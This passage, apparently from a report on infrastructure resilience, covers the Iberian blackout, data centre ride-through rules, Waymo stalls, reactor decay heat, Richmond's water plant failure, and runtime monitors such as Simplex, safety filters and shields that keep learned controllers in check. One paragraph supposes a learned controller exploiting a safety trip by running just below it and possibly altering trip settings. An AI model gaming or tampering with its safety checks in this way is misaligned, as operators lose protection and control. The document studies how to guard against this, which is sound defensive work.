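Operators still had tools that would have lowered the voltage. Only about 58% of the Spanish reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, but staff had to decide on each connection and make it manually, and the final 38 seconds were too short for that. Conventional power stations can adjust reactive power automatically, but several did less than was expected under the rules and faced no penalty for it.

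*Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) reports that Portugal required its renewable plants to help control voltage and had no voltage problem of its own. The failure in Spain still brought down Portugal's grid. More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. The expert panel did not assign liability, but Spain's competition regulator has since opened proceedings against the grid operator and several power companies.

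EPRI, an electricity research institute, describes frequent earlier disconnections in Spain caused by high voltage and interprets them as symptoms of a systemic problem, though each may have looked like a local nuisance at the time. The expert panel now recommends that operators investigate every unexpected disconnection in normal operation, which would provide evidence about settings.

### Why load shedding made the voltage worse

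Both countries had automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when the frequency falls, to bring demand back into balance with generation. Spain had just lost a lot of generation and its frequency was dropping, so the scheme started, and the panel found that it worked as designed.

But customers' equipment absorbs reactive power too, and disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines. As Bialek explains, shedding load therefore pushed the voltage up further, and more generators disconnected. Reducing demand was the right response to the frequency, but correcting the voltage required almost the opposite. The scheme responded only to frequency because its designers had prepared for a shortage of generation.

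In Virginia, the two problems did not conflict in this way. The lost demand raised both frequency and voltage, so operators could reduce generation to lower the frequency and absorb reactive power to lower the voltage. The disturbance was also much smaller relative to the size of the grid.

In the panel's simulations, adding spinning machinery, which slows changes in frequency, did not prevent the Iberian cascade. Spain and Portugal still fell out of step with the rest of Europe. Keeping more reactive power in reserve did prevent the cascade in the simulations.

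Albustami and Taha tested a method that might have given a warning. For each possible event, such as the loss of one plant, it calculates the voltage at every relay and checks which other relays would act before the grid's controls could respond. On a simulated grid with 2,000 nodes, built to reproduce the mechanism of the blackout, it flagged every event that caused a further disconnection. However, the method requires the relays' locations and settings, or at least safe bounds on them, and operators in Spain could hardly monitor the small rooftop systems that also disconnected.

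### Driverless taxis in San Francisco

No learned component is known to have contributed to these grid events. The closest case involving learned components comes from road traffic. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and driverless taxis run by Waymo stopped at junctions and blocked other vehicles.

Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that they can proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many asked for confirmation in a short time that answers came slowly, and the cars waited where they were.

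Stopping to request remote help is sensible for one self-driving car that is uncertain how to proceed. A hypothetical remote team that can answer 100 requests a minute would easily handle ten. But if 1,000 cars request help in the same minute, the last one waits ten minutes in the junction, holding up the cars behind it and possibly a fire engine.

Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and that it would improve its emergency procedures. The first change reduces confirmation requests but also removes some human checks. Waymo attributed the queue to a confirmation procedure it had adopted out of caution, so the incident is weak evidence about errors in trained models.

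Copies of the same software that share a threshold for stopping can all stop at once. If many towns ran the same learned pump controller, and each copy stopped when its input looked unfamiliar, one unusual storm could stop them all. Lowering the threshold to make each controller safer makes a simultaneous shutdown more likely.

Later stoppages in San Francisco had other causes. In July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday traffic ran out of charge and blocked streets for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). Waiting was safe only while the battery lasted. On 18 November, several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused jams, and Waymo suspended its service there, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026).

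Five days later, the company stopped taking passengers in the Bay Area before the next storms arrived, as ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports. Cars taken off the road before a storm can't block a flooded junction, but the company loses fares and passengers need another way to travel, even on days when the forecast is wrong.

### Staying connected, and what it costs

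The most direct remedy is ride-through, the ability of equipment to stay connected during a brief disturbance. A ride-through rule sets how far and for how long the voltage may deviate from normal before equipment may disconnect. *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar, 2025) compares the rules of several North American utilities and grid operators. SPP, a grid operator, expects large electronic loads to run indefinitely between 90% and 110% of normal voltage and to tolerate a dip to about 50% for 0.15 seconds. Dominion, Virginia's utility, asks data centres to stay connected through several reconnection attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each.

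The dips of July 2024 lasted less than half as long as SPP's limit, but they were deeper, at 25% to 40% of normal. A data centre could have followed SPP's rule and still disconnected at the first dip. Dominion's rule fits the 2024 event better because it addresses repeated dips, which the counters responded to.

Savalia writes that for a data centre to ride through disturbances, its owner has to let them reach further into the building, share the site's settings with grid planners, install recorders, and test the site by raising and lowering the voltage by 10% while the computers are running. Some sites need only new settings. Others need new firmware or a redesign that takes years, and some existing sites can't ride through disturbances at all.

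The owner bears these costs, while most of the benefits go to other people. If 100 data centres of 30 MW each share a grid, one that stays connected reduces a 3,000 MW loss by only 1%, yet its owner has put the servers at risk. Voluntary guidelines are therefore unlikely to be enough. Wind and solar plants in North America began with voluntary guidance on the same problem and, as Savalia notes, ended up under mandatory standards.

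Generators have a similar conflict. Staying connected at high voltage may shorten the life of a solar plant's equipment, so a ride-through rule still has to let the plant disconnect before real damage occurs. For Spain, the expert panel proposes that operators keep the normal voltage at or below 420 kV and that plants stay connected during brief spikes above it. This would widen the gap between normal voltage and the voltage at which plants disconnect.

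### Settings that work together

If some units have to disconnect, they can do so at different times. Suppose ten sites of 300 MW each face high voltage that lasts 2.5 seconds. If all of them disconnect after one second, the grid loses 3,000 MW. If their delays are instead staggered in one-second steps from one to ten seconds, only two sites disconnect before the voltage recovers, and the grid loses 600 MW.

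Staggering also distributes risk unevenly. A site that waits ten seconds takes more risk than one that waits one second, and somebody has to assign the delays or compensate the sites that wait longer. Staggering also works only if something brings the voltage down in the meantime. In Spain, each disconnection made the overvoltage worse, so longer delays alone would have slowed the cascade without necessarily stopping it. They would have been valuable together with automatic reactors, which could have used the extra seconds to lower the voltage.

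Protection engineers already coordinate devices along a single power line so that the breaker nearest a fault opens first and the others stay closed. Savalia wants data centres to coordinate their backup systems in the same way and to retire counters that lock a whole campus off the grid. In return, utilities would publish their lines' reconnection sequences so that data centres can design for them. NERC also advises utilities to consider sensitive customers when they program automatic reconnection.

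Planners can also limit how much demand a single fault can remove. They would calculate the largest sudden loss of demand that the grid can absorb, then add up the demand of all the sites likely to respond to the same fault. If the total is too high, new sites would have to ride through the fault or wait for the grid to be reinforced. The limit must apply to the group, because no single building in Virginia came close to 3,000 MW.

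The accuracy of this calculation depends on the settings that owners disclose. If those are in doubt, ERCOT tells its planners to assume that a data centre disconnects when the voltage stays below 75% for 20 milliseconds, and that it doesn't reconnect during the simulation. Owners who can show that their data centre tolerates voltage dips better than this get a more favourable assumption, which gives them a commercial reason to test their equipment and document how it behaves.

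### Coming back

Reconnection can cause a second disturbance. By the time the Virginia data centres were ready to reconnect, PJM had cut generation to match the lower demand. If 3,800 MW of load had reconnected in the same minute, the grid would have been short by about that amount.

How quickly a site should resume drawing power depends on whether it has fully disconnected from the grid. A 2025 draft of the Texas rules, which Zahedi and colleagues describe, would have sites that ride through a voltage dip resume at least 90% of their demand within one second of the voltage recovering. The grid's generators are still running at their old output at that point, so the demand needs to return quickly. Sites that have disconnected would return in turns. Southern Company, a utility, limits increases in demand during normal operation to 20 MW a minute, and at that rate a 300 MW site would take 15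 minutes to return to full demand. A longer wait means more time on diesel, which adds fuel costs and increases the risk that a backup generator fails.

Restoring a grid after a blackout is harder still, because the first sections to restart are small and easy to destabilize. Several restoration attempts in Spain failed. The expert panel recommends clear rules for reconnecting small solar systems, since their power can collapse a newly restarted section.

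### What regulators recommended in 2026

In May 2026, NERC issued an alert asking planners to collect data centres' backup-power settings, models of their protective devices, and the speed at which the centres leave the grid and return to it. On 16 July, six days before data centres disconnected in the larger Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, ordered it to file the first reliability standards for such sites by the end of the year.

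NERC (2026) told PJM's members that this first set covers modelling, studies and connection requirements, but no industry-wide minimum ride-through thresholds. NERC says the thresholds need more technical work and expects to deal with them in 2027. The delay is understandable because the SPP limits would have missed the 2024 dips, but data centres will keep connecting in the meantime, and they are harder to change once they are running.

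Henry's *Large Load Risk* describes a draft paper from a NERC working group that makes eight recommendations on how large sites should behave during disturbances. One is to use the Texas rules on ride-through and controlled return as a baseline for the continent, with local changes where studies support them. Texas regulators had approved those rules in July, as DiGangi (2026) reported in *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*. On 16 November, without waiting for a continental standard, PJM (2026) asked FERC to approve PJM's own requirements for keeping data centres connected.

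The European panel's recommendations, published in March, cover the grid's own controls in more detail. Renewable plants should respond to voltage instead of holding a fixed ratio, reactors should switch automatically, grid operators should check generators' protection settings, and emergency schemes should react to fast voltage changes as well as frequency. All of these measures use existing technology, but they are voluntary.

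Small units remain a weak point on both continents. The version of NERC's standards that passed its final ballot in October applies to sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). Thirty sites of 49 MW with the same settings would fall outside the standards and could still disconnect 1,470 MW of load at once, about as much as the grid lost in July 2024. In Spain, data from two inverter manufacturers showed that far smaller units, rooftop solar systems, disconnected as the voltage rose. The panel wants new rooftop systems to stay connected during such episodes too.

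## Choosing a safe state, and how dependence limits the choice

When data centres in Virginia disconnected from the grid in 2024 and 2026, each one reached what its owner considered a safe state. The computers ran on batteries, and grid operators dealt with the surplus power. Choosing a safe state for a whole system is harder, because some functions have to continue after everything else has stopped. Engineers have to identify those functions and make sure something can still perform them.

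| System | What stopping means | What must continue |
|---|---|---|
| Railway signals | Signals turn red and trains brake | Brakes, and care for passengers on stranded trains |
| Nuclear reactor | Control rods end the chain reaction | Cooling, for weeks or longer |
| Air traffic | Departures wait on the ground | Radio, radar and separation until the last aircraft lands |
| Power grid | Operators disconnect customers or split the grid into areas | Balance and voltage control in each area, and the means to restart |
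| Water plant | Pumps stop and valves close | Pressure in the pipes, and disinfection |

A railway comes closest to being a system that can safely be shut down by stopping it, since a stationary train needs almost nothing to stay where it is. But stopping can still be dangerous. A train on fire in a long tunnel should usually keep going until it is outside, and passengers stuck on a stopped train for hours in summer heat may climb down onto the track.

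Air traffic managers can stop only aircraft that haven't taken off. During the US ground stop of November 2026, controllers still had to land about 3,500 flights before the aircraft ran out of fuel.

Stopping the pumps at a water plant can contaminate water already in the pipes. Pressure keeps dirty groundwater out, and when it drops, groundwater can seep in through cracks. Storage tanks delay this for some hours if they are full when the plant stops.

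### Heat after a reactor stops

Control rods can end a reactor's chain reaction in seconds, but the radioactive material left in the fuel keeps producing heat. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Decay Heat* (1992), this decay heat starts at about 7% of the reactor's previous power, falls to about 2% within an hour and 1% within a day, and then declines much more slowly. For a reactor that was producing 1,000 MW of heat, 1% is 10 MW, enough to boil away about 16 tonnes of water an hour. Without cooling, the fuel eventually melts.

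This heat is easy to underestimate. A classroom exercise in the same chapter assumes that it halves every hour, so a reactor that had been running at 120 MW would produce only 2 kW after twelve hours. The chapter's own figure of 1% of running power after a day implies at least 1.2 MW at twelve hours, about 600 times as much.

The reactor shutdown at Fukushima in March 2011 worked. According to the *Accident Review* by TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, the control rods went in automatically at units 1 to 3 when the earthquake struck. The plant lost outside power, but diesel generators started and cooling continued until the tsunami flooded the generators and the seawater pumps. Fuel in unit 1 began to melt within hours.

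The Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine has much more time because its operators shut down the reactors early in the war, and the fuel has been cooling ever since. In November 2026 the plant had to rely on its emergency generators for the 28th time in the war, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). During an 18-day outage earlier that year, the Dutch nuclear regulator reported that the plant had diesel for another ten days, and that even after the diesel ran out, the fuel would take several weeks to overheat and be damaged (ANVS's *Power supply to Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant under pressure* (2026)).

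Before that outage, staff had raised the water level in the pools that hold used fuel, which gained them some time, Nuclear Engineering International reports. The plant had not lost reactor cooling in the outages of early August, according to the Arms Control Association's *Outages Rising at Zaporizhzhia Power Plant*. But the reactors' safe state still depends on a supply of diesel, years after they stopped.

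### Restarting a grid from nothing

Short of a blackout, grid operators can disconnect some customers or split the grid into areas that each balance their own supply and demand. Rooftop solar power has complicated disconnecting customers. If a neighbourhood uses 8 MW while its panels produce 10 MW, disconnecting it removes a net 2 MW of supply from the grid. The expert panel on the Iberian blackout suggests relays that leave a circuit connected when it is supplying power to the grid, as POWER Magazine reports.

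A complete blackout protects the grid's equipment but leaves people without the electricity they need. The Iberian blackout disrupted trains, traffic lights and telecommunications, according to POWER Magazine.

Most power stations also need electricity to start, because their own pumps, fans and controls run on it. A black start begins with a station that can start alone, such as a hydroelectric plant or one with its own diesel generator. Operators connect it to a line, add a few customers, then bring up another station, matching supply to demand at every step. This creates a small powered island. Before joining two islands, operators have to bring both to the same frequency and line up their cycles.

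*Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that Portugal began restoring power with two black-start stations, while Spain first drew power from France and Morocco and then added its own black starts. Power Peak Digest reports that Spain had eight islands running three hours after the collapse. All of Spain's transmission substations had power by 4 a.m., and the grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), reports that it had restored 99.95% of demand by 7 a.m.

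Telephone links failed at generating companies and local distributors, although the national grid operators' own systems kept working. The panel recommends at least 24 hours of communications that don't rely on public networks, and realistic black-start tests every three years.

A learned component that helps balance the grid on ordinary days could be useless during a restart. The grid would be tiny and unstable, a condition that hardly appears in the component's training data, and the links that supply its measurements might be down. So operators need a restart plan that works without it.

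### The time limit on a response

A safe state helps only if the system can reach it in time. Detecting a fault, deciding what to do and doing it must together take less than the process safety time, the period between the fault and the harm:

detection + decision + action < process safety time

Suppose a small tank at a treatment plant has room for 2 cubic metres above its high-level sensor, and water enters 0.02 cubic metres per second faster than it leaves. The tank overflows 2/0.02 = 100 seconds after the water reaches the sensor. An automatic trip takes 45 seconds to close the inlet valve. An operator who has to notice an alarm and press a button needs 120 seconds.

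| | Automatic trip | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the high level | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Decide and give the command | almost none | 75 seconds |
| Close the valve | 40 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Total | 45 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Water added, at full flow until the valve shuts | 0.9 cubic metres | 2.4 cubic metres |

The trip leaves 1.1 cubic metres of room, while relying on the operator would spill 0.4. Telling the operator to hurry would be a poor solution, since someone dealing with another alarm will need longer than 75 seconds. Lowering the sensor to leave 3 cubic metres of room would give the operator 150 seconds, but normal changes in level would then set off the alarm more often.

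The 100 seconds start when the water reaches the sensor. The fault may have begun much earlier, but a trip can't use the time before its set point is reached, as PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) explains for refineries. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, says in *Process Safety Time* that the limit must also hold in the worst case. If the net inflow could double, the tank would fill in 50 seconds, leaving the trip only 5 seconds to spare.

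Practitioners often leave a larger margin. Instrumentation Tools' *Interlock System Response Time*, a forum page, gives the rule of thumb that a trip should finish within half the process safety time. The 45-second trip meets this rule at the normal inflow but not at the doubled one.

Part of that margin disappears as the equipment ages. Dearden, in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, advises designers to allow for valves and sensors that respond more slowly as they wear or become dirty. If the tank's valve slows by 4 seconds every year, the trip will be too slow after about 14 years, or after about nine if the valve slows by 10% a year, compounded. The trip would still work in every test, so the tester has to time it to detect the slowdown.

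### Eighty minutes without power in Richmond

The water plant in Richmond, Virginia, had minutes to respond when it lost power during a winter storm at about 5:45 a.m. on 6 January 2025. SEH's *Comprehensive Waterworks Evaluation and Cost Estimate* (2025), by engineers the state hired to investigate, reports that a switch failed to connect the second power feed. The pumps stopped, but water kept flowing downhill through the filters into an underground tank, which overflowed into rooms full of pumps and electrical equipment.

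Flooding began within minutes, and the staff on duty could not start the backup generators, according to WTVR's *Richmond's water plant had backup generators* (2025). An electrician arrived after 15 minutes, but power returned only when a supervisor came, an hour and 20 minutes after the failure. Consultants told the city that written instructions on the switch cabinet and an electrician on site might have prevented the worst flooding (WTVR, 2025).

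One automatic defence, a set of batteries meant to close the filter valves, could have acted in time, but the batteries didn't work. Staff did not routinely test them, although reports in 2021 and 2022 had found problems with them, according to Axios' *Richmond's water crisis was preventable, a new report finds* (2025). SEH concluded that the lack of testing "was the cause of the water crisis" and described a workplace where staff had worked around the overflowing tank for decades.

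That afternoon, the city told residents to boil their water, and it lifted the order five days later. An 80-minute power cut had such long effects because the plant could not stay off. Water kept arriving by gravity, so the valves had to move for the plant to stop safely.

### Safety instrumented systems

Chemical plants and refineries add a safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, so that they don't rely on the main controller to stop itself. In the tank, a second water-level sensor would send its reading to a separate small computer that can close a second valve in the inlet pipe. The two valves are in series, so closing the second one stops the water even if the main controller is still commanding its own valve to open.

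The international standard for these systems in process plants, IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), sets requirements for their whole life, from specification to maintenance. A diagram from the standard, reproduced in Purdue University's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511 1*, shows them as one of several layers of protection. A well-designed process and its ordinary controls come first, then alarms and operators, then the safety system. Emergency services and equipment that limits the damage form the outer layers.

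Separate equipment still needs testing. At Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London, petrol overflowed from a tank in December 2005 after its gauge stuck, and the vapour exploded. The tank's separate high-level switch also failed. Protection at other British depots ranged from fully automatic systems to simple manual ones, according to the COMAH Competent Authority (2025), which regulates such sites. Investigators recommended independent, automatic overflow prevention. HSE's later *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* warned that whether level switches work depends on certain details of how they are installed and tested.

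A broken safety switch can go unnoticed for years because it is needed only when the tank is almost full. Suppose such a switch breaks once in 50 years on average. If staff test it every year and repair any fault at once, it is broken about 1% of the time. If they never test it, there is an 18% chance that it is broken after ten years.

With yearly tests, a main controller that lets the tank get too full once in ten years causes an overflow about once in 1,000 years. Suppose a learned controller replaces it and, in a season unlike its training data, makes that mistake every month. Overflows would then happen at a rate of about one in eight years, with no change to the safety system. The operator can't predict the learned controller's error rate well, but can still measure the switch's 1% chance of failing by testing it.

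That calculation works only if the two systems are independent, so the trip needs its own level sensor. A learned controller trained to maximize output may also run just below the trip point, because the trip prevents the damage that would otherwise discourage it. Small disturbances would then set off the trip more often. A utility should therefore count each trip as a failure when it trains and evaluates the controller, and prevent the controller from changing the trip's settings.

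### When the old method is too small

A trip can stop a tank's inflow, but demand for water or travel continues. Suppose an air traffic region can handle 60 flights an hour with planning software and 40 with the manual method. If the software fails when 60 flights are arriving each hour, the backlog grows by 20 an hour, and after three hours 60 flights are waiting.

In the evening, demand falls to 30 flights an hour. If the region is still using the manual method, controllers can clear only 10 waiting flights an hour, and the queue lasts another six hours. With the software back, they could clear 30 an hour and clear the queue in two. Managers would be under pressure to switch it on again before anyone understands why it failed.

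The same failure would have been harmless in the software's first week, when demand was still 40 movements an hour, but it does more harm as airlines fill the extra capacity.

| Demand when the software fails | Queue after three hours | Time to clear by hand in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| 40 an hour | 0 flights | none |
| 45 an hour | 15 flights | 1.5 hours |
| 50 an hour | 30 flights | 3 hours |
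| 60 an hour | 60 flights | 6 hours |

Real queues can take even longer to clear because aircraft and crews end up in the wrong cities. Airlines were still cancelling thousands of flights the day after the November 2026 ground stop (PBS News, *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover from nationwide ground stop*, 2026).

Flights can wait at the gate, but a water plant has fewer options because a shortfall empties its storage and then lowers the pressure. If customers use the 60 units an hour that software lets a plant supply, and staff can supply only 40 by hand, 60 spare units in the reservoir will cover the shortfall for three hours.

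### Keeping the option to switch off

The most reliable remedy is to keep demand at or below what the manual method can handle, but this gives up most of the software's benefit. In the example, it would mean refusing 20 movements an hour, or 116,800 a year at 16 busy hours a day, to avoid a queue of 60 each time the software fails. Unless failures are extremely common, no airline would accept this, with good reason. A partial reserve makes more sense. Limiting demand to 50 an hour would halve the queue, as would hiring enough staff to handle 50 by hand.

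For water, the reserve is storage, which is useful only if it is available when needed. When Richmond's plant failed, construction had reduced the capacity of one of the city's reservoirs. A utility can avoid this coincidence by postponing risky changes to its control software while a reservoir is out of service.

Cutting demand first works much better when the shutdown is planned. If managers limit traffic to 40 an hour before they switch the software off, no queue forms. After a sudden failure, the cut takes time to work. If every flight takes an hour to reach the region, holding departures doesn't reduce arrivals for the first hour, so 20 surplus aircraft still arrive, and the last of them waits half an hour in the air. Managers therefore need to agree in advance which flights to hold and who gives the order.

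Operators can test whether the manual method handles 40 movements an hour by running without the software from time to time. These rehearsals also give staff practice and can reveal problems such as an expired password or a missing data feed. A rehearsal at 3 a.m. causes little disruption but doesn't test the method at full load, while one at 60 movements an hour would create the queue it is meant to prepare staff for. A reasonable compromise is to schedule exactly 40 an hour for a few hours on a quiet weekend.

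People disagree about who should pay for all this, and the sums can be large. In Richmond, SEH recommended improvements costing $31.9 million at the plant and $32.0 million in the distribution system, though the city had probably planned some of them already. A reserve costs money every year but helps only on the rare day when something fails, so a manager with a tight budget has a strong incentive to leave it for a successor.

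Users should arguably pay, because they benefit from the extra capacity every day. Users such as airlines could answer that they did not choose the software and can't make it more reliable. Charging the operator or vendor for each outage would give someone who can improve the software a reason to do so, but a public operator would probably pass the cost on to users or taxpayers. Public funding may also be justified, since a failed water plant harms people who had no say in its budget.

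Interruptible contracts would settle part of the dispute. Electricity companies already offer some factories a lower price for the right to disconnect them first. An air traffic authority could similarly sell 40 firm slots an hour and 20 cheaper ones that it may cancel when the software is off. Airlines that bought the cheaper slots would know that they depend on the software, and everyone would know before a failure which slots would be cancelled first. This would work badly for household water, because families can't give up drinking water in exchange for a discount.

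### The harm a needless stop can do

A trip should not act on the slightest suspicion, because stopping causes problems of its own. Richmond's plant had a brief power disturbance at 4:25 a.m., more than an hour before the main failure. Valves that close whenever the power flickers would protect the basement but also interrupt the water supply, perhaps several times a winter. When a reactor trips unnecessarily, the grid suddenly loses its output and the plant has to rely on its decay-heat cooling. Frequent false trips also tempt staff to bypass the trip system, which leaves them without protection when they need it.

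Engineers can reduce both false trips and missed faults by having sensors vote. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a real high level and, on a normal day, a 1% chance of reporting a false one. If the sensors fail independently:

| Rule for tripping | Chance of missing a real high level | Chance of a false trip that day |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 2% |
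| Both of two | 2% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The two-of-three rule is much better than a single sensor on both counts. However, a shared cause of failure, such as ice on all three sensors, would remove most of the benefit.

Voting does not decide how much suspicion should justify a stop. Let q be the probability that the software is really faulty, H the harm if faulty software keeps running, and S the harm from stopping. Stopping is the better choice when qH is greater than S, or

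q > S/H

Suppose H is 100 and S is 1, in the same unit of harm. Operators should stop the software once they think a fault is more than 1% likely. If people come to depend on the software and S rises to 20, the threshold becomes 20%. Operators would then be right to keep it running despite evidence that once justified stopping it. One benefit of keeping a working manual method is that it lowers S, so operators can justify stopping the software on weaker evidence.

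Some components also prevent accidents, so removing them can lead to more accidents. Suppose a learned component closes valves when it detects a burst water main. Each year it prevents ten serious floods and causes one by closing the wrong valve. Switching it off would mean nine more floods a year. This harm is easy to overlook because prevented floods are hard to count and the flood the component causes will be in the news.

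A utility may be able to keep most of that benefit by removing the component's permission to close valves but leaving its alarms on. An operator would then check each alarm and close the valve. This works for a slow leak, but if a burst floods a street in 100 seconds and the operator needs 120 to respond, the utility must either leave the component in control or install a simpler automatic trip.

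## Runtime monitors and simple fallback controllers

An automatic trip protects a tank by stopping the flow, but some processes have to keep running. Engineers can give these a fallback controller, which is simpler and better understood than the main controller but usually less efficient. A runtime monitor, software that checks the system during operation, switches control to the fallback. The main controller can then be a neural network whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, provided that the monitor always switches early enough for the fallback to keep the process safe.

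### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which grew out of work in the 1990s on upgrading control software in running systems. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the general idea in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008), a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

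Simplex has three parts: a high-performance controller, which needs no proof of safety, a fallback simple enough to verify, and the monitor. They work together in a repeating cycle:

1. The high-performance controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state the system will be in by the time the fallback could take over.
3. If the fallback could still bring the system to safety from that state, the command goes through.
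4. If it could not, the monitor discards the command and puts the fallback in control.
5. Once the fallback has brought the system well away from danger, the monitor returns control to the high-performance controller.

The third step distinguishes Simplex from an ordinary alarm, which goes off when something is already wrong. By then it may be too late for the fallback to help. Simplex also resembles the pair of channels, one complex and one simple, whose joint failure rate an assessor can bound. But in Simplex the simple part has to run the process, not just stop it.

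### The recoverable region

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the fallback can bring the system back to safety without causing harm on the way. For example, a train approaching a red signal at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with brakes that slow it by 1 m/s², has a stopping distance of v²/(2b) = 20²/2 = 200 metres, where v is the speed and b the braking rate. The train is inside the recoverable region when it is 300 metres from the signal but outside it at 150 metres, because it can no longer stop before the signal even though it has not yet passed it.

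To let a computer check this, engineers look for a function V that turns the state x into a single number measuring distance from safety. The region is then

R = {x : V(x) ≤ c}

which means all states where V is at most some bound c. The train's state consists of its speed and its distance d to the signal, and a suitable V is the stopping distance divided by d, with c = 1. At 400 metres V is 0.5, and at 200 metres it is exactly 1.

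V must also never rise while the fallback is in control, or the system could start inside the region and drift out of it. The train meets this condition because each metre of braking reduces both the stopping distance and the remaining distance by a metre.

For more complicated machines, engineers often use V(x) = xᵀPx, a sum of the squares and products of the machine's deviations from its desired state, weighted by the matrix P. The region is then an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere around the desired state. It is usually smaller than the true recoverable region, so the monitor switches too early rather than too late.

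The 200 metres assume that the brakes act instantly. Suppose half a second passes between the monitor's decision and the braking, and that the untrusted controller may accelerate at 1 m/s² in the meantime:

- The train covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 1 × 0.5² ≈ 10.1 metres during the delay.
- It is then travelling at 20.5 m/s, so it needs another 20.5²/2 ≈ 210.1 metres to stop.

The monitor must therefore act at about 220 metres, when V is 0.91. At 10 m/s it must act at about 60 metres, when V is 0.83. No single threshold on V suits both speeds, so the monitor predicts the state after the delay and tests the predicted state.

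This calculation requires knowing only the most the untrusted controller can do in half a second. The monitor doesn't need a model of how the controller chooses its commands, so a neural network is no harder to guard than a hand-written program. The delay still has to fit within the process safety time.

### Switching, filtering and shielding

Simplex switches from one controller to another. A safety filter leaves the main controller connected and changes an unsafe command as little as possible. In each cycle it finds the command u that

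minimises (u − u₀)², subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x)

Here u₀ is the command from the main controller, and u is the one the filter sends on. The safety margin h(x) is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and ḣ(x, u) is the rate at which the margin changes under the command u. Engineers choose the constant α, which sets how fast the margin may shrink. They call h a control barrier function and the inequality a control barrier condition. If α is 0.1 per second, the margin may shrink by at most 10% of its current value per second, so it must shrink more slowly as it approaches zero and never goes below zero.

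For the train, a natural margin is h = d − v²/(2b), the metres to spare if it braked now. The condition then works out as

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

where u is the train's acceleration. At 20 m/s and 300 metres from the signal, the margin is 100 metres. With α at 0.1, the limit is −0.5, so the filter turns any request to accelerate into gentle braking.

A shield blocks any action that could take the system out of the safe region. Researchers use shields mainly in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Suppose the train's program chooses once a second between accelerating at 1 m/s², holding its speed and braking at 1 m/s². With 230 metres left, a train that accelerated for a second would need 241 metres in total to stop, so the shield blocks that option. Holding speed for a second would need only 220 metres, so the shield allows it. A shield can remove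 forbidden actions before the program chooses, or replace a forbidden choice afterwards.

The table shows what each method does when the controller of a train at 20 m/s requests acceleration of 1 m/s².

| Distance to signal | Switching | Filter with α = 0.1 | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 m | Accelerates | Accelerates | Allows all three actions |
| 400 m | Accelerates | Holds speed | Allows all three actions |
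| 300 m | Accelerates | Brakes at 0.5 m/s² | Allows all three actions |
| 230 m | Accelerates | Brakes at 0.85 m/s² | Blocks acceleration |

The switching monitor triggers full braking at about 220 metres. The filter gives a much smoother ride but starts intervening nearly 400 metres earlier. Setting α to 1 would let the train accelerate freely until 240 metres but would make the correction more abrupt.

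The train's filter needs only one division, but many machines need a much harder calculation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) points out that the calculation may not finish in time, or may have no solution if several limits conflict. Filters can also turn on and off rapidly near the edge of the safe region, which wears out motors and valves. The same paper reviews blending, which mixes the two controllers' commands in changing proportions. Blending avoids sudden jumps, but two sensible commands can cancel out. For example, if one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, averaging their commands steers the vehicle into the post.

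Jäger and colleagues conclude that switching suits small computers with strict deadlines. Their argument is reasonable, but they build switching systems themselves and did not test them against the alternatives.

During training, a shield lets the program explore without causing accidents. But the program may never learn why the blocked actions were dangerous, so the shield has to stay on in service. Shields usually need a simplified model with a finite number of states. A train with 1,000 positions and 41 speeds has 41,000 states, which is easy to handle. Ten such trains together have about 10⁴⁶, so a shield for a whole railway would have to treat trains separately or in small groups.

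### Tests on a pendulum and two robots

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tried the method on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor must keep balanced upright. The main controller was a small neural network with 769 adjustable values, which they trained in simulation. The pendulum's state consists of two angles and their rates of change. The fallback was a textbook controller that multiplies the deviation in each of these values by a fixed number.

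The monitor calculated V = xᵀPx from these numbers, switched to the fallback when V reached 1, and switched back to the network when V fell below 0.1. In one test, the network drove the pendulum towards a fall after a hard push. The monitor switched to the fallback, which steadied the pendulum, and the network then resumed control.

Calculating V took less than half a microsecond. The network's command took up to 3.98 milliseconds to arrive, just inside the 4-millisecond control cycle, so the monitor also checked that the commands were fresh. The network and the safety software ran in isolated parts of the same chip, so that a crash or cyberattack on the network's side would not disable the monitor.

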